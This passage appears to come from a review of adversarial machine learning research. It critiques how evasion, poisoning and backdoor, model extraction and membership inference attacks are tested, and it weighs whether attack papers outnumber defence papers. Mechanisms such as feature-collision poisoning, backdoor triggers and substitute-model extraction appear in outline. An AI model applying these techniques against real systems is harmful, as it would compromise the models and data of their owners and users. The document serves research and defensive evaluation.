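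Other testing habits make the published success rates too low in some papers and too high in others, and a reader can't correct for this without rerunning the attacks. Researchers usually stop transfer attacks, which they prepare entirely on surrogates, after an arbitrary fixed number of steps, about 10 when any wrong label will do and 40 when the attacker wants a particular one. When Suya and colleagues let one attack run longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Researchers also often test on easy targets. Almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against an undefended model if the attacker may change the image enough, but when Suya and colleagues halved the permitted change, success could fall below 60%.

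*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers hold attacks to a lower standard than defences. Its main example is a 2023 conference paper about a hospital that uses a model to detect staff looking at records they have no reason to see. In the attack, a nurse or doctor makes extra requests that hide the improper one. The attacker has white-box access to the detection model, which the hospital's IT staff would normally control, and knows much of the access log.

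Eykholt and colleagues checked the second assumption with arithmetic. The log has about 82,500 requests a week, and in the more modest version of the attack the attacker knows 30% of them, about 24,700. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would observe 140. That estimate is probably too low, since one visit can produce several requests and staff see some of what their colleagues do, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 for the assumption to hold. Even an attacker who knew 30% of the log got the extra requests past the detector only 25% of the time, compared with 100% for one who knew all of it. IT staff might well have the necessary access, but they could bypass the detector instead. Eykholt and colleagues call the paper representative, but they chose it themselves, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

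Reviews of narrower topics suggest that limited test settings are widespread. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 studies of attacks that change one or a few pixels. Most describe their methods well enough for others to repeat, and many have rigorous designs, but the range of settings is narrow. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys attacks built with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Thirteen of its papers target GPT-4, 12 target the open model MiniGPT-4, 10 target LLaVA, which is also open, 5 target Claude and 4 target Gemini. The survey warns that its conclusions are less reliable for closed models than for open ones. It misclassifies GPT-4 as open, so its coverage of closed models is better than it suggests. The age of GPT-4 is a bigger worry, because it came out in 2023 and results on it may not apply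 to the models that companies use now.

### Poisoning and backdoors

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers from 15 years of research on poisoning, and counts backdoors as a kind of poisoning. Most of the papers deal with image classifiers, although the research began in computer security in 2006. The early attacks were indiscriminate, meaning the attacker wanted the model to make as many errors as possible. Targeted poisoning and backdoors both date from 2017.

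Research on backdoors concentrates on the simplest trigger, a small patch stuck onto the image. Cinà and colleagues found around fifty defences that researchers had tested against patches, but only eleven tested against semantic triggers, which are natural features such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. They found none tested against one kind of indiscriminate attack, in which the poisoner leaves every label correct and slightly alters the training images, calculating the changes by solving the nested optimisation problem from the first section. Researchers had tested only about a sixth of the defences against more than one kind of attack or trigger. Patches are easy to make and relatively easy to detect, so fifty defences against them are poor evidence that a company could find a backdoor triggered by sunglasses.

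The attack experiments have problems too. Two of the papers on indiscriminate poisoning assume that the attacker can alter almost the entire training set. As Cinà and colleagues point out, it isn't very surprising that an attack works under those conditions. (A later section compares the poisoned fractions in research with what an attacker could reach in a company.)

In some experiments on targeted poisoning, researchers optimise the poison for one image file, train the model, and then test it on the same file. A high success rate shows that the attack works when the attacker knows the exact input in advance. But an attacker who wants a door camera to mistake one person for another can't know exactly what picture the camera will take, because the lighting and angle will differ from those in the original image. Other researchers avoid this problem by optimising on one set of images and testing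 on another. Few backdoor studies have checked whether a trigger still works when lighting or camera position changes.

Results also depend on how the victim trains the model. Many attacks use feature collision, which makes a poisoned training image resemble the target image in the model's internal representation while looking normal to a person. This can work if the victim takes a pretrained model and retrains only its last layer. If the victim trains the whole network, the representation changes and the attack fails completely. The nested optimisation approach can handle full training, but its standard form requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Cinà and colleagues consider that this requires too much computation for modern deep networks, so it is unclear how far success rates from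 small models apply to large ones.

For most of the more than 70 defences that Cinà and colleagues review, nobody had published an attempt to break the defence using knowledge of how it worked. The review lists four papers with such adaptive attacks on poisoning defences. Three of them concern backdoors and together break six defences. All three break Neural Cleanse, a well-known method that searches for a small pattern capable of forcing the model's answer.

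The review is from 2022 and mostly predates the work on language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers 65 papers and records 34 traits of each. It treats an attack's persistence and stealthiness as separate dimensions and proposes seven metrics for comparing attacks. This improves on reporting only a success rate, since a backdoor that works perfectly until the next round of training is a smaller threat than one that survives it.

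### Model extraction

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers on extraction attacks and defences, including preprints. One dates from 2005, but most have appeared since 2016. In the great majority of attack papers, the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs. A smaller, more varied group of attacks exploits physical or software leaks, such as a chip's power use or the time a calculation takes.

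The size of this literature depends on difficult choices about which papers to count. Oliynyk and colleagues left out papers that use extraction only as a step towards evasion. They also list many other names for extraction, including "copy attack", "reverse-engineering attack", "exploratory attack" and "inference attack". A search for "inference attack" will therefore return some papers that are not about training data.

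In a later paper, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers test these attacks. They found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. The rest cover text, graphs, recommender systems, autonomous driving and other areas. They judged that there was too little work in these areas to support general conclusions about methods, so they studied the 47 in detail.

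Of those 47 papers, 45 use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are standard collections of small pictures of handwritten digits, items of clothing, and ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Only eight papers use CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. None attacks a vision transformer, a newer design that was among the best at classifying images. Attacks that work on the easy datasets don't always work on even slightly harder ones. One attack, which queries the target with random noise, copies digit classifiers but is ineffective on CIFAR-10.

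Oliynyk and colleagues also sorted the papers by what the attacker knows: what data the attacker has, whether the attacker knows the target's architecture, and how detailed the target's outputs are. This scheme also has 24 combinations. A quarter of them have no papers, more than half have at most three, and none has more than 11. Attacks can be compared only within a combination, so most of the 47 papers can't be compared with each other.

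The least-studied attackers are those who have data on the same subject as the target's but from a different source. Someone who wanted to copy a company's bird-identification model would probably be in this position, since photographs of birds are easy to collect. Suya and colleagues found much the same gap in research on evasion. A likely reason is that splitting a standard dataset in two and giving half to the attacker is much easier than collecting similar data from elsewhere.

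Papers also disagree about what counts as a successful theft. Some report accuracy, the share of test inputs that the substitute labels correctly. Others report fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the target:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big],$$

where $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ the substitute and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the test inputs. The two can differ a lot. If both models are 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different inputs, they agree on only 80%. A thief who wants a cheap replacement cares about accuracy, while one who plans to study the copy in order to fool the original needs the two to behave alike. A third measure, transferability, is the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that also fool the target.

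No measure appears in all 47 papers. Transferability figures are especially hard to compare because larger changes to an image fool a model more easily, and papers set different limits on the change. In the 12 papers whose limits Oliynyk and colleagues collected, the maximum change ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

The query counts also need careful interpretation. Most experiments use fewer than 50,000 queries, and the most common range is 10,000 to 50,000. Attacks that start with no real images often need more than a million, or at least 100 queries for every picture in the target's training set. Many papers report only the query budget the researchers set, and the attack may have stopped improving well before using it all, so a high count is weak evidence that extraction is difficult.

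Only a small minority of the papers state a threat model explicitly, and a few state one and then test another, so Oliynyk and colleagues mostly had to infer the threat models from the experiments. Only seven of the 47 papers report whether the target started from a pre-trained model. This matters because an attacker who starts from the same public model already has part of what they are trying to copy.

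### Inference attacks

*SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reviews membership inference against language models and compares 22 studies. The researchers count at least ten new attack methods in 2024. Most studies try to determine whether a model's training data included a short passage, typically no more than 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attacks on whole documents or datasets are rare.

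The purpose of this research has changed. Early studies dealt mainly with privacy in models fine-tuned on small datasets. Later ones more often look for copyrighted books or test questions in the training data of large general models. The "attacker" in these later studies may be a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book. A review that counts all these papers as research on privacy attacks will overstate how much of that research exists.

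The simplest attack measures how predictable the model finds a passage. For a passage with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A high score suggests membership. Newer methods refine the idea, for example by using only the least likely tokens or by correcting for how ordinary the passage is.

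To test such an attack, researchers need passages that were in the training data (members) and passages that were not (non-members). Ideally they would assign passages to the two groups at random before training the model. That is easy with a small image classifier but very expensive with a large language model, so many researchers choose the passages after the model's release. They take members from older text in sources that the developer probably used, such as Wikipedia, and non-members from text added to those sources after the training data's cutoff date.

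This is a serious problem because the two groups now differ in age as well as in membership. A test that labeled a passage a member if it mentioned 2014 and a non-member if it mentioned 2023 would do very well on the Wikipedia data without access to the model, so its score would not measure what the model had learned.

Meeus and colleagues built a test much like this. They trained a simple classifier on word counts from 80% of the texts and used it to sort the remaining 20% into members and non-members. The classifier never used the language model. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

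| Texts | AUC reported for the attack on the model | AUC from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Copyrighted books (BookMIA) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | At least 0.97 |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The word counts did at least as well as the attack in every case. On Wikipedia the most useful words were years, including 2014, 2022 and 2023. On BookMIA they reflected formatting, such as whether a text had "didn't" or "did not".

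The last two rows come from an earlier study led by Meeus himself, which tried to avoid the problem by using Gutenberg books with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910, in both groups. But the website had changed the standard text it adds to each book, and the classifier detected the change. When the team removed the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier using word counts still scored 0.89, partly because the more recently uploaded books contained fewer racial slurs.

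These results don't prove that the attacks detect only dates. An attack with an AUC of 0.74 might be detecting some real memorisation, but nobody can tell how much from these texts. A language model may assign a low probability to a passage about 2023 because its training data contained little about that year. The passage would then get a low score whether or not the attack could detect membership among texts of the same age.

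To separate the two explanations, Meeus and colleagues used Pythia, a model whose developers had published a random split between training and test texts. On six kinds of text from that split, the word-count classifier did little better than guessing, as expected with a random split. The attacks also did little better than guessing, with the original methods and five recent ones that their inventors had presented as improvements all scoring between 0.47 and 0.54.

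That is strong evidence against the headline results, but language models may still leak information about their training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test articles also appeared in the training data. A text that shares many phrases with the training data is hard to tell from one that was in it. Another experiment used CroissantLLM, a model whose training data researchers had planted with artificial passages. When a passage appeared 1,000 times, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.70. When it appeared ten times, most attacks were close to guessing. Membership inference can therefore work on heavily repeated text. The risk to an email that appeared once in the training data is probably much lower than the early papers suggested, at least with these methods and models.

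More than ten papers had already used the flawed datasets to test attacks. Others had used them to judge whether a privacy technique worked or whether a model had "unlearned" some of its training data. Such tests could overstate or understate how well a protection worked.

This is why the number of papers on an attack can be a bad guide to how well anyone has measured its risk. Suppose the true success rate is $r$ and paper $i$ reports $r + b + e_i$, where $e_i$ is an error specific to that paper and $b$ is an error that all the papers share because they use the same dataset. The average over many papers approaches $r + b$, because averaging reduces the effect of the individual errors but not of the shared one. The agreement between the papers then makes the wrong answer look well established. The same reasoning applies to extraction, where 45 of 47 papers rely on three easy datasets, and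 to defences that researchers have tested only against patches.

Researchers are slow to correct errors that many papers share, because a new attack is easier to publish than a careful retest of an old one. Oliynyk and colleagues urge conferences to encourage papers with negative results. New membership inference methods have continued to appear, including *AttenMIA* (2026) and *G-Drift MIA* (2026), which cites the critique by Meeus and colleagues.

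Some reviews' selection rules reinforce the preference for novelty. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* includes only papers that propose new attacks and excludes those that test models with established ones. This rule is sensible for a catalogue of methods, but a review of membership inference that used it would include all ten of the new methods from 2024 and leave out the paper that showed why their results were unreliable.

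## Whether attack papers outnumber defence papers

A new attack may be easier to publish than either a retest or a defence. Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University makes the argument about defences in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, and counted papers to support it. Zhang labelled by hand the papers cited in 16 SoKs on AI security and privacy from leading security conferences. Papers counted as attacks if their main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, and as defences if they mainly tried to prevent, detect, limit or certify against such exploitation. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no dominant side.

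After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24. This split of about 55% to 45% isn't very lopsided. Zhang claims only that the imbalance is consistent enough to suggest that defence is lagging, not that the two sides should be equal.

### How much the choice of reviews matters

According to Zhang's text, 11 of the 16 SoKs cite more attack papers than defence papers, but the appendix shows 12. The ratios for individual SoKs range from 0 to 34.4, so one or two of them could decide the overall result. The appendix gives the counts for each SoK, so readers can recalculate the result with some left out. They can't remove duplicates from these counts, because the appendix doesn't show which papers appear in several SoKs.

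| SoKs included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the SoK on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the SoK on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| All 16, with the labels swapped for anti-facial-recognition tools | 752 | 598 | 1.26 |

Attack papers lead in every row, but the size of the lead depends heavily on two SoKs. Removing duplicates also narrows the lead, because it cut the attack count by 18% and the defence count by 8%. The lead could disappear without the SoK on black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues, which cites 172 attack papers. If no other SoK cites any of these, excluding that SoK from the deduplicated corpus would leave 472 attack papers and at least 513 defence papers. Attack papers would still lead if many of the 172 also appear in other SoKs.

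The last row of the table concerns how to label anti-facial-recognition tools, which include methods that alter a person's photos so that a recognition system can't identify them. Zhang counts these as attacks because they defeat an AI system, but someone whose photos a company has collected without permission would probably call them defences.

Most of the variation between SoKs comes from their subjects. The four that lean towards defences have a combined attack-to-defence ratio of 0.33, while the other 12 have a ratio of 2.80. Zhang points out that most of the defence-heavy SoKs are about defensive methods, such as differential privacy, and so don't show that defences are prominent in the field. This is fair, but the same reasoning applies to attack-heavy SoKs. Suya and colleagues, for example, set out to collect black-box attacks, and they cite 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers.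 Zhang nonetheless treats the attack-heavy SoKs as a sign that researchers in those areas put attacks first and defences second.

Zhang also counted the relevant papers in a second group of reviews, ordinary surveys of topics such as jailbreaks, deepfakes and membership inference. The paper gives a ratio of attack to defence papers for 15 of these, with a mean of 2.15. But averaging ratios exaggerates the numerator, which here is the number of attack papers. If one survey cites 20 attack papers and 10 defence papers, and another cites 10 and 20, the totals are equal, but the mean of the two ratios is 1.25. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, a ratio of 1.68. Zhang's mean also omits a survey of machine unlearning that cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it in the totals lowers the ratio to 1.45.

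The median ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.80 for the 16 SoKs and 1.81 for the 15 surveys, so a typical review in Zhang's collection cites nearly two attack papers for every defence paper. The median is probably a better summary than either 1.24 or 2.15 because it is less sensitive to extreme cases, but it still describes what reviewers cite and not everything researchers publish.

### Security venues and AI venues

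The ratio of attack papers to defence papers differs a lot by venue. Among the papers that the SoKs cite, Zhang found 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security venues, a ratio of 2.10, compared with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers from AI venues, a ratio of 1.12. All four of the main security conferences have more attack papers, with ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. Four of the largest AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) have more defence papers, with ratios between 0.71 and 0.95.

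*Landseer* (2026), a study of machine learning defences, fits this pattern. Of the 54 works it collected, 28 came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and only 7 from the four security conferences. These counts are weaker evidence than a ratio, because a conference that publishes more papers on every subject will also publish more defences.

Computer vision is the exception among AI venues, with 4.64 attack papers per defence paper at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV. Zhang attributes this to attacks becoming a standard way to expose weaknesses in image models, while defences struggled to earn lasting trust. The SoK on black-box attacks probably accounts for some of the skew as well, since Suya and colleagues collected attacks on image classifiers and searched the vision conferences for them. The two highest ratios may also rest on very few defence papers, as a ratio of 17 could mean 17 attack papers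 and one defence paper.

Zhang suggests that AI venues are more open to defence research. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) gives a less flattering explanation. Nicholas Carlini and three colleagues had just broken all thirteen recent defences they tested, and he was worried about how many broken defences the top conferences accepted. The latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defences against adversarial examples, and there weren't enough reviewers who knew how to check them, so some bad papers got in by luck.

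If he is right, the near-balance at AI venues partly reflects weaker checking. A paper still counts as a defence paper when its defence is broken, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers later broke more than 50 defences from top machine learning venues. But nobody has compared the error rates of the two kinds of venue, and security conferences also accept flawed defences at least occasionally. Carlini, in *yet another broken defense*, describes one that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted in 2024. Its creators changed it after he reported a bug, and he then found a bug in the new version.

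### Whether defences are catching up

In Zhang's yearly counts, attack papers begin to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap is widest in 2021. Zhang thinks the later narrowing is more likely due to citation delay than to defences catching up, because SoKs take a long time to write and publish. Five of the 16 SoKs came out before 2024 and couldn't have cited most recent work. Both counts also fall after 2022, even though the field was growing fast.

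The gap between attack and defence papers can narrow simply because SoKs take time to pick up recent work. Suppose researchers publish 100 attack papers and 50 defence papers every year, and SoKs have so far picked up all the older papers but only a fifth of last year's. The chart would show 100 and 50 for the earlier years and 20 and 10 for the last one. The gap would fall from 50 to 10 while the ratio stayed at 2. Finding out whether defences are gaining requires comparing ratios across years in a corpus that covers each year equally well.

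### The Belfast estimate

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues roughly estimate almost the opposite, with 29% of papers mainly highlighting risks and 71% proposing solutions or recommendations. The ratio of attack to defence papers is therefore about 0.41, or nearly two and a half defence papers for every attack paper.

It is unclear whether the estimate covers all 323 academic papers in the study or only the roughly 84 (about 26%) that companies wrote alone or with universities. It refers to "all research papers", but appears in the section on industry, directly after a passage about research by companies. The narrower reading fits better with the section on academic research, which describes research on attacks as "hundreds of papers" and research on defences as a "similar body of knowledge". If the estimate covered all 323 papers, only about 94 would be on attacks, and well over twice as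 many would be on defences.

The Belfast team also classified papers differently from Zhang. They divided papers into two themes and counted recommendations and guidance as defences, whereas Zhang discarded papers that were neither clearly offensive nor clearly protective. For 40 attack papers, 40 technical defence papers and 20 guidance papers, Zhang's method would give an attack-to-defence ratio of 1 and the Belfast method 0.67. But this can't explain much of the disagreement, because the Belfast team also say that hardly any of their academic papers contain specific guidance.

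Sampling probably explains more. The Belfast search terms favoured defences and left out evasion. Two of the terms, "differential privacy" and "homomorphic encryption", are large fields in which people can work for years without studying a particular attack. In Zhang's table, the SoK on differential privacy cites 31 defence papers and no attack papers. Zhang's corpus is probably skewed towards attacks, because many of the SoKs are about a single class of attack.

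Zhang's count deserves more weight because its labelling rules are explicit and its dataset is public, while the Belfast figure is a rough estimate with an uncertain scope. Still, the fact that the two figures differ is a good reason not to treat 1.24 as a property of the field. Zhang acknowledges that the corpus reflects how SoKs and surveys represent the research, and suggests classifying papers from a large publication database instead.

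Reviews that search for papers directly have found a stronger lean towards attacks in at least one area, the security of language-model agents (systems that plan and use tools with some independence). *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reports 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper in a corpus of 85. A second coder checked 15 of the papers and agreed almost completely on which were attacks, defences or frameworks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists 64 papers on attacks and 18 on defences, or 3.6 attack papers for every defence paper.

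Chu's ratio may be somewhat too high, because the search terms included "attack", "jailbreak" and "poisoning" but not "defence" or "mitigation", and Chu coded the papers alone. Still, the ratio in both reviews is about twice the median in Zhang's collection, and only a large bias could produce it if attack and defence papers were equally common.

### Why defences might be harder to publish

The idea that attackers have the easier job is an old one in this field. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, used adversarial examples to illustrate why it seems to be true. Zhang argues that the difference carries over into publishing, partly because the two kinds of paper make different kinds of claim. If $A$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, an attack paper needs to show that

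$$\exists\, a \in A : a \text{ succeeds},$$

while readers expect a defence paper to show that

$$\forall\, a \in A : a \text{ fails}.$$

One successful attack is enough to show that a system is vulnerable or to refute a claim that a defence is secure. The attacker can also choose convenient conditions. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their data. Some attacks reconstruct the data from these updates, and they tend to work best when an update comes from a single training example. A defence also has to work in more realistic conditions, without making the model much less accurate.

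Eykholt and colleagues write that researchers have broken so many defences that peer reviewers now suspect any new one of inadequate testing, even when they can't point to a flaw. Those proposing the defence have little time to run more experiments during the review period, so the paper gets rejected, and over time people have less reason to work on defences. Eykholt and colleagues also think that reviewers define defence too narrowly. Reviewers expect the model itself to withstand an attacker with unlimited access, and give little credit to ordinary security measures around it, such as detecting when someone sends thousands of similar queries.

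Carlini agrees that reviewers ask too much, but he thinks this favours papers that overclaim. In his experience, a defence paper had to claim very good results against every kind of attacker to be accepted. He says that such claims are basically always wrong, while good papers with more limited claims get rejected. Researchers who test their own defence thoroughly may also find that it doesn't work and be left with nothing to publish. Rewarding people for producing more defence papers could therefore lead to more broken defences, so it would be better to reward modest claims and thorough tests.

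Language models may make these problems worse. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial machine learning for language models isn't making progress, and that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. It is fairly clear what counts as an error for an image classifier, which has one task, but a general-purpose language model has no single task to secure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* adds that attacks on these models need so much computing power that many researchers will lack the means or the incentive to test other people's defences. Fewer defences would then be publicly shown to fail, even if they were no better than before.

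Zhang's other explanations concern novelty, cost and secrecy. Each new model is a new target, and showing that it fails in some way is often enough for a paper. Attacks can also be much cheaper than the matching defences. Researchers with off-the-shelf equipment can recover details of a neural network from physical signals a chip gives off, but protecting the chip may mean redesigning it. Finally, companies have good reasons to protect their models but few to explain publicly how they do it. In one SoK in the collection, the researchers say they knew of no industry defences against several kinds of model extraction. Such defences may exist, in which case the published literature makes defence look scarcer than it is.

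All of these explanations are plausible, but Zhang doesn't test them. The obvious test would be to compare acceptance rates for attack and defence papers submitted to the same conference, but the paper contains no data on submissions. Carlini's figures suggest that AI conferences had no shortage of defence submissions in 2020. Security conferences may receive fewer defence papers or reject more of them, and the right remedy would depend on which.

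### Objections to the call for more defence research

Zhang considers two main objections. One is that a young field needs attack research first, because people can't build good defences until they know how systems fail. Defences built too early may be weak or misleading. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as some work on reconstructing data in federated learning has done.

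Zhang replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction for years, so another attack paper in these areas is probably worth less than a better defence. This is reasonable, though the poor quality of many membership inference experiments suggests that some of these threats are less well understood than one would expect from the number of papers. Zhang also argues that if the imbalance existed only because the field was young, the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. This second argument is weak because the gap can widen while the ratio stays the same, as it would if a field went from 20 attack papers and 10 defence papers to 200 and 100.

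The high ratios in research on agents give the objection some support, since agents are a new subject. Zhang accepts a moderate version of the objection, in which some areas still need mostly attack research and others should now shift towards defence.

A related objection is that much attack research is useful to defenders. Carlini (2024) argues in *Why I attack* that people can't fix something if they don't know it is broken, and that only an adaptive attack properly tests a defence. He says he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else combined. If so, very few people do this kind of testing. Under Zhang's rules, a paper that breaks a published defence normally counts as an attack paper, so more testing of defences would raise the attack-to-defence ratio even though defence research needs that testing.

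*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), from the neighbouring field of data anonymisation, makes a similar argument. It recommends stricter measures of how well attacks work, which would make many of them look less severe. But it says conferences should accept new and interesting attacks anyway, because researchers need to find weaknesses before criminals do, and a low-risk attack today may inspire a dangerous one later. If AI security conferences followed this advice, they could correct exaggerated claims about attacks without publishing fewer attack papers.

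The other main objection Zhang considers is that the real shortage is of defences that organisations can use. Many published defences are slow or expensive, reduce a model's accuracy, or require changes to hardware. More papers of the same kind might do less for security than engineering and maintenance would. Zhang largely accepts this, and widens the proposal to include work on deployment, benchmarks, secure hardware and ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang still considers public research necessary, because defences that exist only inside companies don't help anyone else find out what works. Zhang does not settle which incentives would bring these changes about.

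The Belfast study gives this objection some support. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues describe most academic methods as prototypes and found no evidence that anyone had deployed the defences they reviewed. So even if 71% of papers propose solutions, as they estimate, companies may still have very few defences they can use.

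## Which defences are studied and at which stage of a system's life

Most published defences are designed to make the model itself withstand an attack, and the most common is adversarial training. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues report that 64% of the papers they analysed focus on empirical defences, which are supported by experiments but not by proof. The 64% is probably a share of the defence papers only, because it appears in a passage about defences, but they don't say so.

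The study lists five families of defence: adversarial training, cleaning inputs before the model sees them, gradient masking, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy. Gradient masking hides the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out which small changes will fool the model. None of the five is specifically for finding backdoors or poisoned data, so the study is a poor guide to defences against attacks on training.

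*Strategies for protection against adversarial attacks in AI models* (Shayea, Zabil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 51 papers from 2021 to mid-2024, selected from 1,988 records in four databases. Of these, 27 propose or improve a defence, 10 deal with robustness, 7 present an attack together with a defence, and 7 concern malware, intrusion or anomaly detection. Only three of the 27 use text, and the rest use images or graphs. These counts represent journal research better than the field as a whole, because all 51 papers are journal articles and more than half of the 1,988 records came from ScienceDirect, a single publisher's database. *Landseer*, by contrast, found more than half of its defence papers at three AI conferences. Shayea and colleagues also list ordinary virus scanning as a protection against adversarial attacks, although such scanning protects computers rather than AI systems.

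Adversarial training is also the defence most often tested in research on tabular data. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, 18 of 53 studies tested their attacks against it. Another 19 tested against no defence.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Those conferences published 3 such papers in 2020 and 51 in 2023. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, for example by searching it for a trigger or retraining it to stop responding to one. Another 33% change the training process, and fewer than 5% clean the training data beforehand. Defences that work on finished models suit a company that downloads a model from someone else, but they start after the attack has succeeded.

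*Defense-in-Depth Model of Countermeasures against Adversarial AI Attacks* (Mulgund, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sorts countermeasures by what they do for an organisation. Preventive controls, such as adversarial training, stop an attack. Detective controls, such as an alarm for unusual inputs, reveal it, and corrective controls, such as removing a backdoor, repair the damage. The paper finds that researchers emphasise automated preventive and detective controls, and it calls for more work on procedures and regulatory compliance. A procedure might set out who can approve a new source of training data, or what staff should do when a model behaves strangely.

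Corrective controls are much more prominent in the backdoor literature, and no title in Mulgund and colleagues' reference list mentions backdoors. Research on procedures may be scarce partly because researchers can't publish an approval rule as a machine learning result.

### How the main defences work and what they cost

At each step of adversarial training, a program alters the current batch of images, within a set limit, to raise the model's loss as much as possible, and the model then trains on the altered images. The finished model resists evasion, but mainly the kind used in training. A model that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker on the object.

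The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Papers often don't report how accurate an undefended model would be, which makes this loss hard to see. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the comparison for 186 models. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The most accurate undefended model classifies 99.5% of ordinary images correctly, so the defended model makes about 13 times as many errors on them.

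Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared the defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss on four benchmarks ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

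Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Suppose that a share $a$ of inputs are attacks, that the undefended model gets all of those wrong, and that every error costs the same. Choosing the most robust CIFAR-10 model over the most accurate one then reduces the total number of errors only if

$$75.28\,a > 5.9\,(1-a),$$

which requires $a$ to be above about 7%. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,300. The right choice for a photo-sorting app could therefore be wrong for a security gate.

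**Certified defences** mostly follow one of two approaches, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson explain in *LipNeXt* (2026). One limits how sharply the model's output can change. Let a classifier produce a score $f(x)$ whose sign decides between two classes, and let $K$ be a number such that moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the score by more than $Kd$. To change the answer, an attacker must push the score past zero, so the answer is safe from any change smaller than

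$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

With a score of 2 and $K=4$, the safe distance is 0.5. Finding a small enough $K$ is hard. One way is to multiply the limits for each layer, but if each of ten layers might double a change, the product is 1,024 and the safe distance shrinks to about 0.002, even though the real network may never stretch a change nearly that much. Hu and colleagues build their layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate data without stretching it and so keep $K$ at 1.

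The other approach is randomised smoothing. The standard version, from 2019, makes each noisy copy of the input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the model gives the same verdict on at least a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, the verdict is safe within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify. Smoothing works with any classifier and, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), scales to larger models and datasets than exact verification does. It is expensive in use, because the model may have to process thousands of copies of one image, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

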